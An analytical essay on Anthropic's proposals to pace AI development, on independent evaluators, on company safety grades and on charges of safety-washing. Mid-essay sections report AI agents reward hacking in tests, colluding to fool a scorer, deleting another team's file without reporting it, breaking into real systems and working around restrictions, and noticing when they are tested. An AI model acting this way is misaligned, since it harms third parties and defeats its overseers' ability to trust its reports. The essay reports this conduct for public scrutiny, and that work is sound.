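Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it began giving a METR team embedded access in October and was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the six METR evaluators can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal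 AI Tools* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable because a full report might teach criminals how to get past a safeguard, but readers have to trust that Anthropic removes only what it must.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR. METR has disclosed these ties and that it shares a building with some AI laboratory staff.

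The last objection is the strongest. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisors, who can order it to change its practices. METR can usefully tell the public that Anthropic has broken a promise, but it can't force Anthropic to keep its promises. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) presents the idea as promising but warns that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

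### From stopping alone to slowing together

The phrase "pacing the frontier" came from a public statement by AI company employees in July 2026, not from Anthropic. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the signatory list saved on GitHub on July 28, has 1,134 names, including 533 people from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. The think tank IFP puts the eventual total at over 1,300.

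Amodei published his essay on September 12 (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress. Governments would have to help, partly because competition law can forbid such agreements between rivals. He also wanted democracies to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they could verify it. He did not call for a halt to training.

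Amodei thought a general pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. By 2026 the models had become an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and he believed an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reasonable explanation for changing his mind, but it also means Anthropic dropped its promise to pause just as pauses were becoming more useful.

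In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown that left every company in its current position would suit the leader. OpenAI had also said in a June policy blueprint that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab".

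The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its signatories made voluntary commitments, including a promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. On December 3, Reuters reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls were due a month later. Auditors could help check whether companies had slowed development, but hiring auditors does not itself slow it.

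On November 30 Amodei went further and proposed a law with a "speed limit" on using new models to improve their successors. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a small version of this limit. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was also delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

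Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared Amodei's September plan to driving toward a hidden cliff and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After seeing the 14-day offer, he said he should have written 85 instead of 50.

Häggström supposes that reaching the most dangerous abilities might take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the year or two that Amodei says researchers need. Both totals probably overstate the delay, since work with older models would continue during each wait. The voluntary 14-day wait is therefore far too short by Amodei's own standard, though he calls it an experiment and a first small step.

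Amodei still considers stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he gives no threshold or test for that belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### The dispute over perplexity

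On November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities that would rise over time. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal brings back the basic idea of Anthropic's 2023 policy, but as an agreement between companies.

Such an agreement needs a measure of ability that every company accepts. OpenAI suggested perplexity, an idea from its chief scientist, Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. Suppose a model gives the correct next three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Multiplying these gives 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The model did as well as if it had chosen among four equally likely words each time, so its perplexity is 4.

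Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and it follows the scaling laws that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan helped discover. In 2023 Anthropic suggested using cross-entropy loss, the logarithm of perplexity, to track effective compute for its own tests.

But on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan argued against relying on perplexity. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but said the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning.

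Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program, so it can make the model much more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near the limit could keep making its models more capable by doing more reinforcement learning. That could increase the risk, since many safety researchers fear that rewarding success teaches models to pursue it by any means.

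A company that wanted to look less advanced could game the number by leaving out training material similar to the test text, or by submitting a version of its model that had become worse at predicting ordinary prose. Companies would also have to agree on the text and keep it secret, because a model trained on it will predict it unusually well.

Testing what models can do is more informative but harder to sustain. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models in 2024 scored about 20% on a test of reproducing research results, and 15 months later they scored nearly the maximum. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the longest task METR could measure. An agreement based on such tests would constantly need new ones, and companies would argue over each of them.

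Even a perfect measure would work only on models that companies admitted to having. Inspectors can look for a large data center, but they can't tell from outside what models it is training. Embedded evaluators could examine records of computing use and test the strongest internal model. To enforce a 14-day wait, they would also have to decide which work counts as improving capabilities. That may be unclear, since a tool that finds errors in training code might help with both safety and speed.

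Checking Chinese developers would be harder still. IFP recommends that the US government use its talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to begin with regulation at home. An American law could put inspectors in every large American laboratory without waiting for China. But American companies would then slow down while Chinese ones continued, and Anthropic gave the same problem as its reason for no longer promising to stop alone.

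## Whether safety-focused developers' models behave more safely

For now, ratings of companies, tests of models and reports of accidents are the available evidence on whether a developer's cautious reputation predicts safer models. A good rating for a company doesn't show that its models are safe, because its products may not behave as its purpose and constraints would suggest. Evaluators inside AI companies may one day give outsiders a good view of how each developer's models behave.

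### How experts grade the companies

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition came out in July. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3. It gave this to seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode.

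The experts considered 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4 for an A.

| Company | Overall | Score | Current harms | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
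| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | 0.88 | C- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | 0.87 | C- | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral (France) | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

Anthropic led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. The experts thought poorly of every company's plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports the experts' complaint that all four leading American and British companies, including Anthropic, had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause.

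Critics can object that these grades reward disclosure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether the company filled in the institute's own survey, which four companies did not. The top three companies all got their best grade for information sharing. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and has trouble distinguishing a secretive company from a careless one.

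Averaging the other five grades leaves the top four companies in the same order, so the objection alone doesn't overturn the ranking. But disclosure affects the other areas too, because the experts can't give a company credit for a test it never published.

The institute also organized an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and signing it is another of the 37 indicators. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first investment round, co-founded the institute. The outside experts set the grades, though, and a C+ seems unlikely to reflect favoritism toward Anthropic.

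The companies rank differently on current harms, the area closest to model behavior. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no safety framework, but both got a C-, well above Meta's D-. Even this grade combines models' test scores with company decisions on matters such as user privacy and military work, and the experts criticized Anthropic for "questionable military engagements". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

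### How often the models cheat

A more direct comparison appeared on December 1, when the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One part of the tracker measures reward hacking, which means satisfying the checks on a task while violating its purpose. For example, an AI agent that has to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests.

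In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes how Gray Swan put each model through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces, repeating each variant five times. Gray Swan counted a run as cheating if the agent tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that undermined it, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

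The table sets some of the results beside the grades from the summer.

| Model | Developer | Developer's grade | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | C | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | C | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | C+ | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | C | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C+ | 14.1% |
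| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | C | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | F | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | C | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. OpenAI made the best-behaved model, although Anthropic had the best company grade. Google DeepMind made the worst-behaved model, but its Gemini 4 Neon was only about four percentage points behind Anthropic's best. Gemini 3.8 Flash was almost 55 points behind Neon. On this test, knowing the specific model was more useful for predicting behavior than knowing which company made it.

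Small differences between the top models mean little because the scores have margins of error. Gray Swan's range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 0.8% is just below that range, but it has a margin of error too.

Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is relevant when OpenAI comes first in its tests. Gray Swan publishes its data for each model but keeps the test questions private. This prevents developers from training on them but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

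### Why one company's models differ so much

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat. If a training task has a loophole, a model that exploits it gets the reward without doing the work, and may learn to look for loopholes in other tasks. Developers can reduce this by closing the loopholes or penalizing the cheating they detect. Two models from the same company can behave very differently because they may have trained on different tasks, with different amounts of this correction.

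The British government's AI Security Institute similarly concluded that cheating depends substantially on "the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", not only on how capable the model is. The Decoder quotes this conclusion in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

A company's record can change quickly. According to the news site Forkast, the nonprofit evaluator METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released in November, cheated in about one in 90 runs of Gray Swan's test. The tests differ, so nobody can calculate the improvement from these results, but OpenAI's mission and legal structure can't explain a change that fast.

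### Other tests give other rankings

The British institute measured cheating in hacking exercises, in which a model searches a simulated network for a hidden piece of data. It counted any shortcut that broke the rules or went outside the task as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, over 475 runs for each model, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%.

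That puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, the reverse of Gray Swan's order. But these were older models doing a different kind of work, and the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the best of the three OpenAI models is about 11 runs out of 475, which could easily be due to chance.

The wording of the instructions also strongly affects how often models cheat. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment by the security company Dreadnode with 22 models and 23 hacking tasks. When the researchers listed the forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Four models cheated more under stricter instructions, so the wording can also change how models rank against each other.

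Measuring cheating also depends on detecting it. The British institute, usually called UK AISI, asked the models afterward, and they described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that human inspectors and AI judges make mistakes too. It plants known loopholes in the tasks so that a program can automatically record when a model uses one. This should make the count more reliable, though it won't catch cheating that uses other loopholes.

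Cheating is only one kind of bad behavior. Gray Swan tests whether attackers can take over an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or document that it reads. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks. A company seeking good publicity could choose the test on which its models did best.

### The incidents of 2026

Models have also misbehaved outside simulations. The best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation during a cybersecurity test traded more than 70,000 messages about how to fool the program that scored them. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its part five days later.

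OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that three models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Anthropic announced the findings on July 30 and said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the models connected to the internet.

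The search had missed some records. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) says that it found them in August while preparing material for METR, and that they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did), had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

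On August 4, UK AISI disclosed that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had misbehaved in its tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, reports that their unauthorized actions included trying to trick a person into running malicious code. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as was its usual practice then, and the model was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models.

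In October Anthropic disclosed some milder cases. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions, including some that protected data. Some of the sites involved belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the harm to be minimal, but it withheld many of the details to protect the organizations.

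### How the companies handled them

Neither company has a clearly better record here. Hugging Face went public about OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did, and UK AISI went public about Mythos 5 before Anthropic did. Anthropic found its models' four break-ins itself, but it began searching only after the OpenAI incident became public, when the oldest break-in was about seven months old.

Anthropic deserves credit for continuing to search after its first attempt and for publishing what it had missed. A company that only wanted to limit the damage could have stopped at three incidents. The October report also covered cases that outsiders might never have connected to Claude.

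Anthropic's explanations changed over the summer. In July it stressed the faulty setup, as it did in a letter to Congress that it later walked back. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model talks itself into whatever conclusion lets it carry on, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing, because a faulty setup explains how Claude could reach a stranger's computer but not why it broke in.

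Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

### Why the public record can mislead

The number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how thoroughly it looks for them, so the company reporting the fewest isn't necessarily the safest. Suppose one company's models break into ten outside systems, and it searches thoroughly and reports nine. Another company's models break into 40, but it hardly looks and reports four. The second company has the better public record even though its models are more dangerous. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in only because it went back to its files.

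Openness therefore gets a company better grades from the Future of Life Institute's experts but worse headlines in the press. A developer that cares mostly about headlines has a reason to search less for problems in its models.

The rates also depend on what people count. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000, while Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one in five of UK AISI's runs. These rates are not directly comparable, because UK AISI counted a wider range of actions and deliberately gave the model internet access, whereas most of the runs Anthropic searched may not have had it.

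A model may also recognize that it is being tested. Willison quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Haiku 4.5, an earlier model, which often remarked during simulations of extreme situations that it was in a test. Anthropic declined to publish the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would really behave. If GPT-6.2 Astra recognizes Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, its 0.8% result may partly reflect how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

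The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a simulation, can be worse, because a model that behaves badly only when it believes nothing is real will then do actual damage. In all four break-ins that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

Cotra also warns that a developer may train a model until it does well on alignment tests without making it more trustworthy. Gray Swan's private questions make this harder, but a developer can still train on similar ones.

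### What the results support

Companies' safety practices and their models' behavior do seem loosely connected. The two companies with the best grades made the seven models that cheated least, and xAI, which got an F, made one that cheated in half its runs. But Gemini 3.8 Flash doesn't fit the pattern at all, and with so few companies, a single model can make a big difference.

The connection also doesn't show that worrying about catastrophe makes a company's models behave better. OpenAI and Anthropic can spend more than most rivals on fixing their models. Any business also wants an agent that doesn't delete others' files, so commercial pressure could produce much of the same improvement.

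A low rate of cheating also doesn't show that a far more capable model would accept human control. Cheating and resisting control may be related. Faisal describes Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A high rate is therefore a reason to worry, but a low one is only mildly reassuring, because a more capable model may cheat in ways that testers don't notice.

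Better evidence would come from an outside group that ran the same private tests on every developer's new models for several years and searched every developer's records for incidents in the same way. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, though people question both the evaluators' independence and the state of their science. For now, Anthropic can fairly say that its newest models cheat far less than Grok 4.7 on Gray Swan's test, but it has no good evidence that they behave better than OpenAI's models.

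## The charge that Anthropic's safety branding misleads

Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its rivals, although it has no good evidence that its models behave better than OpenAI's. Some critics say this image misleads people. They think Anthropic is reckless rather than too frightened of AI, and that talking about safety helps it get away with this.

### The MisAnthropic Statement

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers, writers and campaigners published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of:

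- warning that recursively self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control, while it "races to build it first"
- using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public"
- having "quietly weakened its safety pledges"
- having "lobbied for self-serving regulation"
- making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good"

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. It also organized the one-sentence warning about extinction that Amodei signed in 2023. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, has advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, and another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded xAI.

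The signatories said openly that they were responding to the share offering. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reports about 430 signatures by the evening of November 19, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 by November 24. Investors don't seem to have minded, since the shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price.

### How opponents came to sign the same text

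The signatories include Nate Soares, who thinks that superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause. They also include the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has argued for years that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, and Guillaume Verdon, a co-founder of effective accelerationism, whose followers want AI as fast as possible.

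The wording made this possible. The signatories say that Anthropic warns of AI escaping human control, but not whether the warning is right, so Pinker can read the passage as a charge of hypocrisy. Verdon has no reason to miss the old safety pledges, but he can agree that Anthropic weakened them, and accelerationists already thought the company wanted self-serving rules and too much power. Soares and Meindertsma can accept every claim, though they would also accuse Anthropic's rivals of racing.

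*‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Hendrycks's explanation that the signatories all fear a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The signatories did not estimate the risk from AI or say what Anthropic should do instead, and doing either would probably have lost them many signatures. The long list of names is good evidence that very different people distrust Anthropic, but poor evidence of how dangerous it is. If Anthropic dropped every safety commitment and announced that it was an ordinary software company, nobody could call it a hypocrite and Verdon might be satisfied, but Soares would be more alarmed.

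Campaigners also have to explain why they single out the company with the best safety grade. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, gives her answer in the essay *Anthropic delenda est* ("Anthropic must be destroyed"). She calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company". She says it does the same harm as its rivals by trying to build superintelligence, and further harm by popularizing the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it.

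### What would prove safety-washing

Elmore calls this "safety washing". The term is modeled on greenwashing and means using safety language to gain trust that a company's conduct does not justify. To prove it, a critic must show that the company's conduct contradicts a statement it made, that the company knew this, and that people relied on the statement. Volkswagen's diesel scandal met all three conditions. The company advertised its cars as clean while its engineers programmed them to cheat on emissions tests, and customers bought them believing they were clean.

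A company can be dangerous without meeting this standard, because it may sincerely believe something false or be open about doing something reckless. Elmore's main complaint could hold even if Anthropic isn't lying, since a sincere company could still make a reckless project look respectable.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, says in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude for fraud and to steal Mexican government data. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, she said it was shedding a "veneer of safety". She may be right about Anthropic's priorities, but the company did not hide them, since it wrote in its first scaling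 policy that the policy was about catastrophes.

### Warning about self-improvement while building it

The signatories are right that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while trying to achieve it. Constantin reports the Center for AI Safety's complaint that the company presents this research to investors as a core advantage. But Anthropic put the warning and the plan in the same prospectus, so it did not deceive anyone who read it. The complaint is a charge of recklessness, and its merit depends on whether the participation argument is sound.

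*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, 12 days after the statement, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. That is a substantial step for a company that had been on the stock market for less than two weeks. But the pause does more to prevent misuse than to slow the race, because Anthropic can still use an unreleased model to help build its successor. The 14-day wait and the delayed training run that Amodei announced the same day address the signatories' complaint more directly, though both are short.

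### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Many employees chose Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so they would have good reason to feel cheated if that reputation were false. Jacob Coxon resigned in early September 2026 with a series of posts on X. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

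Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon said people at Anthropic understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first".

If Coxon is right, Anthropic's employees mean what they say about danger, which is evidence against deliberate safety-washing. But their sincerity doesn't make their conduct better, since most people would blame a driver who knows the brakes are faulty more than one who doesn't.

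Anthropic replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. City AM reports that the company also pointed to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the newspaper describes as setting out when to slow development. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to stop regardless of what rivals did. The newspaper's description is still literally true, because the policy keeps two conditional promises to delay, but many readers would imagine something much stricter. If the wording came from Anthropic, the company gave a false impression of its policy.

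Amodei and Coxon then disagreed about what the resignation meant. Amodei claimed that Coxon was not mainly worried about Anthropic. As Soares points out, Coxon rejected this, and the posts support Coxon. Coxon did suggest that people at OpenAI understood the danger less well, which may be what Amodei had in mind, but he had just left Anthropic and he blamed both companies by name. Amodei misdescribed a former employee's views in a way that made Anthropic look better. He may have misread the posts, though, so this doesn't prove that he meant to mislead anyone.

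### What Anthropic told its early investors

The oldest complaint about misleading investors is that Amodei led the early investor Dustin Moskovitz and the writer Gwern Branwen to believe that Anthropic would not advance the frontier. Some employees deny that Anthropic ever explicitly committed to this. The dispute became prominent in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and advertised its best version as outperforming GPT-4.

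The written record does not settle whether Anthropic's safety branding misleads. In its 2023 strategy statement, Anthropic said only that it tried to be careful about demonstrating new capabilities. A month later, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic planned a model ten times more capable than the best at the time. The company also predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Investors who read that document must have understood that Anthropic wanted to lead.

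A company could build such a model and not release it, so the fundraising plan doesn't strictly contradict what Moskovitz and Branwen remember. But it is hard to see how Anthropic would have earned back the money without releasing it. If Amodei did make the promise, releasing Claude 3 would have broken it.

To call this safety-washing, a critic would also have to show that Amodei never meant to keep the promise, and that Moskovitz heard it before he invested and was influenced by it. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, which suggests Amodei was sincere at the time. He may have described a current intention that his listeners took for a permanent policy, though that would still be a reason to get such assurances in writing.

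### What state officials wanted to know

Anthropic told investors a great deal about its dangers in 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company even warned them its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". A company that used safety only to attract investors would be unlikely to describe it as a risk to their money.

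Some officials wanted more than warnings. In October the New York City comptroller, Mark Levine, urged Anthropic to postpone the offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the speed of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. The following month, officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico wrote to Amodei and the board. 夏 (2026), in *Anthropic上市前遭质疑*, a report for the Chinese news service Cailian Press, lists their three requests:

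- an explanation of how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of control and models that blackmail people or break into computers
- more power for ordinary shareholders, including an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and more information about how the Long-Term Benefit Trust works
- a public report on what delaying a model would do to Anthropic's revenue, cash, profits and ability to pay its debts

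The officials wanted all this before trading began. Maryland's comptroller, Brooke Lierman, said the pensions of teachers, firefighters and police officers were at stake. New Mexico's treasurer, Laura Montoya, called the requests a bare minimum that every AI company should meet before selling shares to the public.

The request for more shareholder power conflicts with the request to manage existential risk, because shareholders with more votes could block a costly pause. But the founders could also use their control to race, and ordinary shareholders could do little to stop them.

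The request about delays is the best of the three. Anthropic says it might hold models back, but it must pay its computing bills whether or not it releases anything. A report showing how long it could afford to wait would help outsiders judge whether its talk of slowing down is realistic. In 2023 Anthropic promised to keep its finances ready for a pause, so it was once willing to plan for one.

### Weakened pledges, lobbying and "not a safe AI company"

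The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its safety pledges, but mostly wrong that it did so "quietly". Anthropic published the new policy in February 2026 and explained why it had dropped the promise to pause. Some smaller changes were quieter, such as the one it made to its security standard eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025. People who know Anthropic only by its reputation may not have noticed any of these changes, and the company has little reason to point them out.

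The claim about self-serving regulation fits the leaked draft bill well but hardly fits California's SB 53. The draft also comes close to safety-washing. In June Anthropic had publicly set a high standard for overriding state laws, but in October it privately offered Congress a text that fell short of that standard. Amodei says he had not read the draft, so the contradiction may have been a failure of management.

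"Not a safe AI company" could mean that Anthropic can't guarantee its models are safe, which Anthropic accepts. It could also mean that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals. The experts who graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute disagreed with that, though they gave Anthropic only a C+. Soares probably means that no company building superintelligence is safe. Anthropic has called itself an AI *safety* company, which describes what it works on, but people can easily hear that as a promise that its products are *safe*, a confusion that benefits the company and that its critics also take advantage of.

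The claim that Anthropic wants to amass power is mainly about its motives. The company is gaining power, but so are its rivals. Karpf notes that Anthropic boasted of a $30 trillion market for its products, the kind of figure that attracts investors who have never thought about safety.

### Nathan Calvin's nine items

A month before the statement, Nathan Calvin of Encode AI had made the same case in more detail. Anthropic had just defended its leaked bill, and Constantin reports that on October 19 Calvin called the defense "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine things it had done. Amodei replied two days later, and Mowshowitz summarizes his answers.

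| Calvin's item | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business that predates his call to slow down |
| It has deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
| Claude leads 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It uses huge amounts of computing power to speed up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop | Necessary for flexibility |
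| It wrote a second, weaker safety framework with nothing binding on internal use of models | Necessary for flexibility |
| It told Congress that Claude's break-ins came from a faulty setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals, then walked this back | Anthropic could have handled it better |
| It said "you can't do safety from second place" | The same |
| It gave Congress a draft bill that would override state laws and make it very hard to block a dangerous model | The same |

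凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026) also reports Calvin's claim that if OpenAI had done these nine things, people at Anthropic would have treated them as proof of greed and indifference to human life. This is a fair test, and Anthropic does badly on it. OpenAI also designs chips, buys enormous amounts of computing power and is trying to automate AI research, and Anthropic's supporters hold this against OpenAI.

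The chips are the least damaging item, since any company with such large computing bills would want cheaper hardware. Using Claude to speed up AI research is much harder to dismiss as ordinary business, because Amodei thinks it may need limits. The work began before he called for a slowdown, but that doesn't explain why it continued afterward.

The second framework has a legal explanation. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes under that law. Anthropic wrote a separate document for this purpose, so it can probably break its own scaling policy without breaking the law. Most companies' lawyers would recommend a separate document, but having one weakens Anthropic's claim that SB 53 turns voluntary promises into binding ones.

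The letter to Congress comes closer to safety-washing than anything else on Calvin's list or the signatories'. Anthropic made a reassuring claim about its models to legislators who might have relied on it, and a few weeks later it found faults in the models themselves. There is no evidence showing whether anyone at Anthropic knew the claim was wrong when the company sent the letter. The company may instead have reached a convenient conclusion before it finished investigating. Anthropic withdrew the claim, which counts in its favor.

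### Amodei's nine choices

Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that "strong antibodies against corporate power are a healthy feature of a free society". He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been good for safety and bad for business, and argued that they far outweighed those on Calvin's list. He acknowledged that each of the nine has a possible selfish explanation.

| Decision | What Anthropic gave up | Another explanation |
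|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 and other state laws | Goodwill in Washington | Rivals must now publish what Anthropic already did |
| Strict biological safeguards | Customers whose harmless requests it blocks | A biological attack using Claude could ruin the company |
| Delaying its Mythos-class models | Part of its lead | It may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone |
| Publishing *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Some political goodwill | An essay takes little money and builds influence |
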